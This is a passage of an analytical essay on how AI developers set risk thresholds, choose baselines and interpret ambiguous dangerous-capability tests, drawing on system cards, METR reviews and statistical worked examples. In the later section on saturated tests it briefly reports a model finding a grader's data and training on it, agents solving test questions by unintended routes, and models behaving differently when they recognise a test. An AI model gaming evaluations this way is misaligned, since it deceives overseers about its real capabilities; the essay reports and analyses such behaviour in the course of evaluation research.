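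The other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task. However, the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and its uncertainty range included no effect.

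Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and two in five of those with access to it never uploaded an image for a model to interpret. The models dated mostly from the first half of 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of what late-2026 models could do for a novice.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what already exists, while absolute risk is the total. Uplift over a web search is one measure of marginal risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk generally sensible and easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare for their probabilities to be estimated reliably. Marginal risk also describes what a release would change. If anyone can already download an equally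 capable model, withholding a new one deprives ordinary users of it and may barely hinder an attacker.

The argument becomes more controversial when the baseline includes rivals' models. By October 2025, at least six companies' frameworks referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly, and some allowed the developer to relax its safeguards on that basis. The comparison is sound only if the developer knows what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, which is hard to establish even for the developer's own models. It also requires that attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since one model may be strong where the other is weak. Some harms, such as those from bad health advice, also increase with the number of people using unsafe models,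 even if every model is equally unsafe.

Meta's 2025 framework uses an extreme form of relative threshold, in which a model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies release models that can each make the scenario possible, neither model meets that condition, even though the danger is greater than with only one.

Critics see marginal risk as an excuse that every developer can use. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI developers to a poorly secured laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that other laboratories' carelessness would not make that risk acceptable. One commenter replied that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. The poster disagreed, giving an example in which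 three developers each pose an independent 80 percent risk.

If three developers each carry an independent risk of 80 percent, the total risk is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 percent. If one developer stops, the other two still leave a risk of 1 − 0.2² = 96 percent, so each developer can correctly claim that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. The three contributions add up to 9.6 points, and nobody takes responsibility for the remaining 89.6. If each developer's risk were 1 percent instead, the total would be 2.97 percent and each would add 0.98 points, almost its full 1 percent. Marginal risk therefore understates a developer's responsibility most when the absolute risk is highest.

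Courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed at five mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable. European transport regulation uses a relative standard that gives companies less room for this argument. The GAMAB principle, a French acronym for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so a railway can't justify one by comparing it with the most careless operator's.

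Anthropic tries to consider both absolute and marginal risk. Its policy requires it to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company's marginal contribution is small. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that affected its decision. These rules make absolute risk harder to ignore but don't set a limit on it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the inclusion of both kinds of risk in the company's August 2026 assessment. Anthropic also defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A single company can't prevent those risks, though the other companies can each reduce the risk from their own systems.

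### How a baseline drifts

If each new system becomes the baseline for the next, small permitted losses can add up. Let S₀ be the first system's score and M the margin. The next system may score as low as S₀ − M, the one after that S₀ − 2M, and the nth successor S₀ − nM. With a margin of 2 points, the score can fall 10 points over five releases, even though each one passes its test.

If each release may increase risk by a fraction g over the previous release, the increases compound. Starting from an initial risk R₀, the risk after n releases can reach R₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ. When g is 5 percent, ten releases can raise the risk by about 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ − 1).

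| Releases | Lowest permitted score, moving baseline | Lowest permitted score, fixed baseline | Highest permitted risk, moving baseline | Highest permitted risk, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 88 | 88 | 105 | 105 |
| 5 | 80 | 88 | 128 | 105 |
| 10 | 70 | 88 | 163 | 105 |

*Illustrative figures, with a margin of 2 points on the score and 5 percent on the risk.*

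These are the largest losses the rules permit, and actual losses may be much smaller. In the Swedish trial, the best estimate was that AI reduced interval cancers. Statistical uncertainty also leaves some room for safety, because the worse end of the confidence interval has to fall within the margin. If the margin is 2 points and the standard error is 0.5, the measured loss can be at most about 1 point. A larger test shrinks the standard error, so the developer can release a system that is closer to 2 points worse, which can allow faster drift.

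Another breast-screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD, shows how drift could begin. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI reading alone was non-inferior to standard reading, with a detection ratio of 0.98 and an interval from 0.93 to 1.04. The best estimate is a loss in detection of about 2 percent, which may be acceptable for the work it saves. But if a hospital adopted AI alone and then used it as the baseline for a cheaper system, that system could pass even if it detected fewer cancers still.

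Drift can happen much faster if developers use one another's models as baselines, because any developer's release can then raise the baseline for all of them. Five developers with two releases a year each would reach the 63 percent in a single year. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may look safe because it adds little risk, while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Its review of safety frameworks also found that developers did not consistently specify whether their baseline included existing AI models. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep" and treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

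With a fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, help that earlier models already provided still counts towards the threshold. The drawback, according to the Forum, is that a developer might hold itself back while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Once free models exceed the threshold, every comparable new model will exceed it too, so the test no longer distinguishes a release that adds danger from one that adds almost none.

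An old baseline also becomes harder to reproduce. Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on the control group's devices and across the laboratory's network, and four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasionally using AI for the study. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, it will be harder to find people who are used to working without it.

A limit on how much dangerous help an AI system may add over a baseline becomes stricter as the baseline ages, because the help from all later AI systems accumulates. A minimum safety standard can instead become looser. If a rule required a driverless car only to match the human drivers of 2021, and human-driven cars kept getting safer, the rule would eventually allow a driverless car that was more dangerous than a human-driven one.

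A developer could reduce both problems by using two baselines. For example, it could require each model to score no more than 2 points below its predecessor and no more than 4 points below a fixed reference model. If two releases each lost the full 2 points, the 4-point limit would block a third such loss. The developer could still replace an outdated reference model, but would have to do so openly, whereas a moving baseline changes automatically with every release.

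### What an average can hide

A system can beat its baseline on average and still be worse for some people. Suppose an existing diagnostic tool has an error rate of 10 percent for every group of patients. A new tool has an error rate of 6 percent for nine tenths of patients and 20 percent for the rest. Its average error rate is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.4 percent, so it passes a superiority test if the sample is large enough, even though its error rate for one tenth of patients is twice that of the existing tool.

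Gommers and colleagues looked for differences of this kind and found that AI helped radiologists catch more cancers across age groups and breast densities. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that the share of cancers caught rose from 60 to 71.1 percent in women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see. But there was no similar improvement for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

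Requiring a system to pass in every subgroup would be safer but can be impractical, because each group has fewer people and therefore a wider confidence interval. If a system that is truly as good as the baseline has an 80 percent chance of passing in each of ten independent groups, it has only an 11 percent chance of passing in all ten. A developer can limit this problem by naming in advance the few groups where a failure would matter most. If it chooses them after seeing the results, it can leave out the groups in which the system did badly.

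Averaging over different kinds of crash raises the same issue. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. But a crash type's share of the total can rise even when its rate falls. If human drivers have ten rear-end and ten intersection crashes over some distance, and driverless cars have four and one over the same distance, rear-end crashes rise from 50 to 80 percent of the total while falling by 60 percent in number. Researchers also need mileage to find out whether any type has become more common. A later comparison had mileage data, covering 56.7 million Waymo miles, and examined eleven crash types separately. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

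Very severe failures are the hardest to compare because they are rare. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences only in less severe crashes. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet has the same rate, its chance of covering N million miles without a fatal crash is e^(−N/100), which falls to 5 percent when N is about 300. The fleet would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate was lower. With one fatal crash, it would need about 474 million. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026. A company could show that its cars have fewer minor crashes long before it knows whether they have fewer fatal ones.

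The average may also be the wrong quantity for biological attacks, because an attack requires only one person or group to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no type of participant whom AI helped unusually much, but they had enough successes to check this only for cell culture. They could not tell whether any of the four people in the AI group who completed the core tasks would have failed without AI.

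## Deciding when test results are ambiguous

A developer with a clear threshold and a sensible baseline may still get a result that doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on. Unless its release rule covers such results, the developer decides what they mean after seeing them.

### One score, two decisions

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can do more than 50 percent of the tasks in a dangerous domain. It tests a new model on 40 such tasks, and the model solves 22, or 55 percent. With so few tasks, luck can change the score considerably. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 69 percent, so the model's true success rate could easily be above or below the threshold.

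Two rules that sound much alike now lead to opposite decisions.

| Rule | When the developer may skip the safeguards | Decision at 22 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards unless the test rules out danger | Only if the whole interval is below 50 percent | Add them, because the interval reaches 69 percent |
| Add safeguards only if the test shows danger | Unless the whole interval is above 50 percent | Skip them, because the interval starts at 40 percent |

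The wording of the rule affects the decision only if the model solves 14 to 26 tasks.

A larger test would help, but the number of tasks grows with the square of the precision. To estimate a success rate p to within w either way, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ w²

tasks. For 5 points either way around 55 percent, that is 3.84 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 0.05², or about 380. Even then the interval would run from 50 to 60 percent and only just settle the matter. If the model had scored 52 percent, the developer would need an interval of 2 points either way, and about 2,400 tasks.

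Few developers have 380 good tasks of this kind, since experts may have to write each one and check the answers. Running the model ten times on the same 40 tasks is much cheaper and reduces the effect of luck in any single attempt, but it provides little information about how the model would do on other tasks.

### The costs of the two errors

A developer facing an unclear test result can make two mistakes. It can release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs (a miss), or it can add safeguards that the model doesn't need (a false alarm). The developer can set the burden of proof for a release by comparing the harm each mistake would do. A school, for example, evacuates whenever the fire alarm rings, although most alarms are false, because ten minutes in the playground does very little harm compared with a fire.

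Let q be the probability that the model is above the ceiling, given all the evidence, D the cost of a miss, and F the cost of a false alarm. Assuming that the safeguards work, adding them has the lower expected cost when

q × D > (1 − q) × F, or equivalently q > F ÷ (F + D).

In the worked example, q is about 73 percent, assuming every success rate was equally likely before the test. Whether that is high enough depends on the safeguard.

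| Safeguard | F | D | Add it if q exceeds | Decision at 73 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter on dangerous requests | $20 million | $1 billion | 2 percent | Add it |
| A year's delay, counting only the developer's losses | $4 billion | $1 billion | 80 percent | Release now |
| A year's delay, counting everyone's losses | $10 billion | $100 billion | 9 percent | Delay |

*Invented figures.*

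The last two rows differ because much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer, which loses sales and falls behind rivals, while most of the harm from a miss would fall on other people. A developer that calculates honestly from its own losses can therefore require far more proof of danger than the public would want.

The two rules in the worked example reflect extreme views about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Someone who adds a safeguard only when 97.5 percent sure of danger is treating a false alarm as 39 times as bad as a miss (0.975 ÷ 0.025). Someone who leaves it out only when 97.5 percent sure of safety is reversing that ratio. The second view is easy to defend when the safeguard is a cheap filter against a weapon that could kill thousands. It needs more argument when the safeguard is a long delay, because the delay also withholds whatever good the model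 would do.

The developer can also postpone the decision and test further. This is worthwhile if the new result could change the decision and will arrive in time.

### When the test itself is in doubt

The analysis so far assumes that the 40 tasks measure the right thing. If they don't, increasing the number to 380 will only measure the wrong thing more precisely. Statistical noise is the easier problem because developers know how to reduce it and by how much, whereas they have no formula for how far a score on written tasks reflects the ability to help a real attacker.

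Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released in September, contains examples of both problems. Anthropic offers Mythos to vetted users and Fable, the same model with stricter safeguards, to the general public. Two long virology tasks tested whether the model could design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The 0.81 is so close to the threshold that ordinary noise could account for the difference.

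In another test, the model had to design pieces of DNA that would assemble into a dangerous virus but pass the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. It met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten, far short of the ten required for even Anthropic's "low concern" level. But Anthropic has little confidence in the test, because the automatic grader may reject some designs that would work and accept others that would not.

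A third test used virology questions with images. Anthropic had recently updated the software that runs it, and gave scores from both versions for two earlier models:

| Model | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right, since both models scored far above the human experts' average of 0.221. But if the ceiling had been 0.57, the choice of software would have determined which of the two models crossed it.

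Expert judgement can also be ambiguous, because experts may disagree. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts gave it a 3 (comparable to a knowledgeable specialist) and another gave it a 0, so the average of 2 matched none of their ratings.

Doubts about a test can support either treating a model as dangerous or calling the result inconclusive. Anthropic doubted its biological tests but still treated the model as dangerous. It also tested whether the model, without its usual refusals, could conduct a campaign to manipulate people. The score fell within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people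 as targets. Both judgements may be reasonable, but nobody could have predicted them from the scores.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for models that pass the quick biology tests but may still not be dangerous. A wet-lab trial, in which people carry out real laboratory work, is a more realistic test. Anthropic supported an extensive one, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

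It is hard for trials to keep up with model releases. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and the one for Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. An eight-week trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, starting the day Mythos 5.1 came out, would have ended on 27 October. Even if the researchers had recruited everyone in advance, they would have had less than two weeks to analyse the results before the next model came out.

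A late result is still useful if it shows danger. If novices did much better with last spring's model, they would presumably do at least as well with this autumn's. But a finding that the old model gave no help is weak evidence that its successor gives none. At the current pace of releases, laboratory trials can show that a line of models has become dangerous but can hardly ever rule out danger for the newest one. A developer that requires danger to be ruled out will therefore have to keep its safeguards on more or less permanently.

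In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. Although it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, it switched on the filters and the stronger protection against theft that a model over the threshold would have needed.

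OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI said it was treating the system as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its alert threshold for help with such weapons, and it added safeguards while it continued to assess the model. OpenAI took the same approach to Astra's cyberattack capabilities in August 2026.

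Whether the model crossed the threshold matters much less to the release decision once the safeguards are on. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judges the model to have the relevant capabilities, but it later writes that the model "may" cross the threshold and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having those capabilities. Anthropic also explains that it may spend less time on this question when the safeguards are already in place.

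Adding safeguards as a precaution is sensible for one company, but Anthropic itself points out a drawback. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and other developers to act. A developer that has added safeguards just in case has much less evidence to show them. Precaution also inconveniences ordinary users. In cybersecurity, Anthropic has chosen a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and expects its filters to keep blocking some harmless requests.

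Anthropic has been less ready to assume that its models have crossed the next biological threshold, which covers help with new kinds of weapons. To test Mythos 5.1, it paired biologists with experts in using AI and gave five teams 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This might suggest that the model was making up for missing expertise, which is close to what the threshold describes.

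Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, citing the model's lack of original ideas, its poor strategic judgement, and its tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still kept the extra restrictions on advanced biology that it had introduced with Mythos 5, which were part of the protection that crossing the threshold would have justified.

The evidence on Mythos 5.2 was similar but stronger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from two more exercises with 16 participants each. In one, 13 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and in the other, 14 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again placed the model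 below the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with this decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, Anthropic is never obliged to change its conclusion, even if the figures keep rising with each model.

### The AI research threshold in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for AI research, where tests were less helpful. In early February 2026, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. As with the biological filters, Anthropic took a precaution without deciding that the rule required it. It published a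 report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's February risk report put the risk of a catastrophe from automated research at "very low", and METR (2026) reviewed the case for that rating. According to METR, most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR considered this weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and its own earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could speed up research substantially well before fully automating it.

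Sixteen answers can establish little about what the whole staff thinks, and the staff as a whole might be wrong. Even if all 16 people had been chosen at random and had all said that the model could not replace a researcher, up to 17 percent of the staff might still have thought that it could, at 95 percent confidence.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. By the time of its review in May, it had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. So Anthropic's decision was probably correct, but the evidence it gave was inadequate. The same survey might have produced the same reassuring answer even if the model had been more capable.

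#### Just under two

Anthropic replaced its policy later that February, and the new threshold could also be crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

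The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had access to this version, calculated from one of the company's indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

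The estimated factor of 1.97 was below the threshold of two, but no estimate of this kind is accurate to within 0.03, so Anthropic did not know whether the true factor was above or below the threshold. The public wording presented this ambiguous result as negative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. METR calls this an early-warning threshold and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. "Plausibly" is weaker than "probably", and Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

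#### How fast is twice as fast?

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Over 11 weeks, its researchers examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main public evidence came from an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Brinsa and Lorica, 2026) reports the following estimates.

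| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same data with other assumptions about how hard the test tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, as the interval from 40 to 69 percent included the ceiling of 50. Anthropic would have been over the threshold if the rule had required it to rule out a doubling, but not if the rule had required it to prove one. The interval also covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so collecting more scores would not necessarily settle which estimate to use.

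The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that it rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 because it included recent models that Anthropic had used internally but not released. Someone who had only the public models could still argue that capability had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace.

The choice of baseline period is another source of doubt. If Anthropic was progressing unusually slowly before October 2025, a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration. Suppose the index had risen by 10 points a year in the baseline period and by 19 points a year since then, which is an acceleration of 1.9 times. If Anthropic had once managed 13 points a year without much help from AI, the acceleration relative to that earlier pace is only about 1.5 times.

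METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current increase to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than a doubling. Anthropic's policy refers to both the old pace and the pace without AI as baselines, but requires only that automation plausibly explain much of the doubling.

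Finally, the index mostly measures well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check. Choosing which experiment to run next is a large part of research and is much harder to score. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated their own productivity increase at about 12 times, but a researcher who prepares an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. Sam McCandlish, the officer in charge of Anthropic's policy, acknowledged that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

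Much of the evidence that might have narrowed these doubts is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. But publishing it might not have produced agreement, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

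#### Two answers in two days

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study, thought the matter was already clear. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's findings with the text of Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

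Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this, since Anthropic can cross the threshold if it either observes a doubling or expects one. The card also drew on an evaluation by METR (2026), which found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR made these observations on 23 September, before completing its larger study, and they mainly concerned whether a model could replace researchers, which is the other route to the threshold.

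In his review of the card, Mowshowitz objected to the decision on Mythos 5.2 because METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 only days before. His objection has some merit, since reading only the card would have given the opposite impression from reading the filing.

A good reason to let expectations count is that faster progress can only be proven late. Anthropic admitted in its filing of 2 November that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. The filing does not specify which future models it means, how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but was not free to publish them.

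### When precaution is expensive

In most of these cases, the developers gave up little by being cautious. Anthropic's biological filters were ready and, by its own account, affordable. The sabotage report took staff time but did not hold back Opus 4.6. OpenAI gave up more when it paused part of its work on Astra, so developers do sometimes make real sacrifices on uncertain evidence.

At higher levels of danger, the safeguards may cost much more or not exist yet. RAND's most demanding security standard is meant to withstand the most capable states' highest-priority operations. Anthropic cites RAND's view that meeting this standard is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If a developer can't build the safeguard, the only cautious response to an ambiguous result is to stop. A false alarm then sets the developer back months or years, which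 gives it a strong incentive to re-examine whether the model really crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has declared the AI research threshold met, but this has not yet required it to accept a long delay based on a forecast that might be wrong. The plans that Zinner describes include recording all critical development work, using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour, and investing in security research, all of which a company can do while it continues to train and release models. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. The declaration is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will report an unwelcome finding, at least in a document where investors could sue over an omission, but much weaker evidence that it would accept such a delay.

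Mowshowitz, writing about the August risk report, expects developers to follow the purpose of their thresholds rather than the text. He thinks a developer would change or work around a threshold that a seemingly harmless model had technically crossed, and would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it stayed below the line. He would prefer developers to honour a threshold even when they believe a particular crossing shouldn't count. His prediction is fairly reassuring about obvious cases. In an ambiguous case, the purpose of the threshold doesn't settle what to do, so the outcome depends on the developer's own view of the danger.

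A developer could limit its discretion by writing down in advance how probable a danger must be for it to add each safeguard, and what it will do if it can't estimate the probability. It could also commit to publishing its best estimate, and the range around it, with its verdict. Confidentiality would sometimes prevent this, but it probably didn't rule out publication in August. Anthropic let METR publish the figure of 1.97 in November, when the models it described were almost four months old.

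## Tests that are saturated, replaced or chosen after the results

A developer that decides in advance how to treat an unclear test result also has to name the test. But months pass between that commitment and the release, and by then the test may no longer measure what it did when the developer chose it.

### How a test stops working

Most tests for dangerous capabilities are informative only while models fail them. A model that fails simplified research tasks presumably can't replace a researcher, but one that passes them all may or may not be able to. When every new model passes, the test is saturated, meaning scores are too high to tell one model from another.

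This is easy to follow in the system cards of Anthropic, which give cut-offs alongside the scores.

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 | 0.477 | 0.483 | 0.574 |
| Small research projects in AI | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |
| Making code for AI chips run faster (best run) | 100 times | 252 times | 190 times | 399 times |
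| Making the training of a small language model faster | 4 times | 17 times | 34 times | 52 times |

After Opus 4.6 saturated most of the automated tests of AI research, Anthropic reported some of them in April for comparison but did not use them in its decision. In September, it did not run them for Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model and on measures of how fast the company's research was progressing. In July, Mowshowitz (2026) had complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the company was "going on vibes" in this area and showed no signs of fixing the problem.

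An index that combines many tests can still be saturated. When Anthropic introduced such an index in April, most of its tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less certain. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored about 162, with a confidence interval that extended 7 points above the estimate but less than 4 below it. One would expect this asymmetry when a model has faced many easy questions and few hard ones.

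A test can also become unreliable because its answers leak. On a 2025 mathematics competition for American high-school students, Opus 4.6 averaged 99.79 percent, and Anthropic suspected that answers in the training data had inflated the score. Models can also come across answers during a test. After publishing the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic improved its checks for cheating on a web-research test and found 11 more questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and the agents still solved eight of them. The leak had very little effect on the overall score, which fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on them. Anthropic excluded such runs from the scores.

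Leakage affects ceilings and floors differently. On a test of dangerous capability, it makes a model look more capable than it is, which leads to a false alarm. The developer can also cite leakage to dismiss a high score that might be genuine. On a test of safeguards, leakage makes the model look safer than it is. A model that saw the test's harmful requests during training may refuse all of them but still answer others. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

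New tools cause a different problem, because they can raise the score of a model that hasn't changed. Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert needs about 8 hours to achieve a 200-fold improvement and about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold one, so the change of scaffold took the model from roughly a day's work to more than a week's. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on a set of command-line tasks, the model passed 57.5 percent of them with one scaffold and 64.7 percent with another. A score measured at release may therefore be out of date a few months later.

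### Keep the old test or replace it

If a developer keeps a test that has become far too easy, it honours its promise but burdens harmless models. A new test may measure the danger better, but the developer will be choosing that test and its cut-off when it already has a fair idea of how its next model will perform.

One of Anthropic's biological trials shows how hard it is to judge such a change from outside. Biologists with PhD-level training use the model to write a full laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders check 18 critical points, and a failure at any of them would ruin the procedure. Anthropic had registered an average of fewer than 4.5 failures as an important signal of growing capability. In February 2026, after further analysis and advice from experts, Anthropic lowered the cut-off to 1.8. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged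 6.6 failures. Two months later, Anthropic reported an average of 4.3 for Mythos Preview, which would have met the old cut-off but not the new one.

There is a good argument for the new cut-off. If the 18 points fail independently and with equal probability, then at an average of 4.5 failures the chance of a protocol with none is 0.75¹⁸, or about 1 in 180. At an average of 1.8, it is 0.9¹⁸, or about 1 in 7. Real failures aren't independent, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the old cut-off would have been met while nearly every protocol was still useless. With only 12 people using Mythos Preview, their average of 4.3 is also hard to distinguish from 4.5. Still, the best of the 12 protocols contained two critical failures, so to meet the new cut-off of 1.8, the average user would have to do better than the best one did in April.

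Anthropic had also changed what the trial was for. In February it was one of the tests for the company's higher biological threshold. Anthropic then rewrote its policy, and by April the trial was among the tests for known weapons, where strong safeguards were already in place. This makes sense because the trial uses a published virus and the higher threshold now concerns new weapons. But after both changes, a result that would earlier have been an important signal had hardly any consequences.

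Anthropic's set of six computational biology tasks lasted an even shorter time. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower cut-off on all six, so the tasks could no longer rule out the higher threshold. Anthropic omitted them in April, citing new concerns about how it had specified and scored them, and noted that they had played only a very limited role in earlier decisions. The concerns may be valid, but people look harder for flaws in a test that has just given an unwelcome result. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have found the same flaws if the model had failed the tasks.

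A developer can also keep a test but change what its results mean. One test measures whether a model can design viral DNA that escapes manufacturers' checks. In April, the "high concern" level was escaping every screening method for at least one pathogen. By September, Anthropic had defined it as meeting all the criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. Mythos 5.1's one success in ten could have been enough under the April definition, if that design escaped every method, but not under the September one. Anthropic already distrusted the test and plans to drop it, so the change probably did no harm, but someone reading only the September card would not know that the definition had changed.

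### Choices that remain after the results

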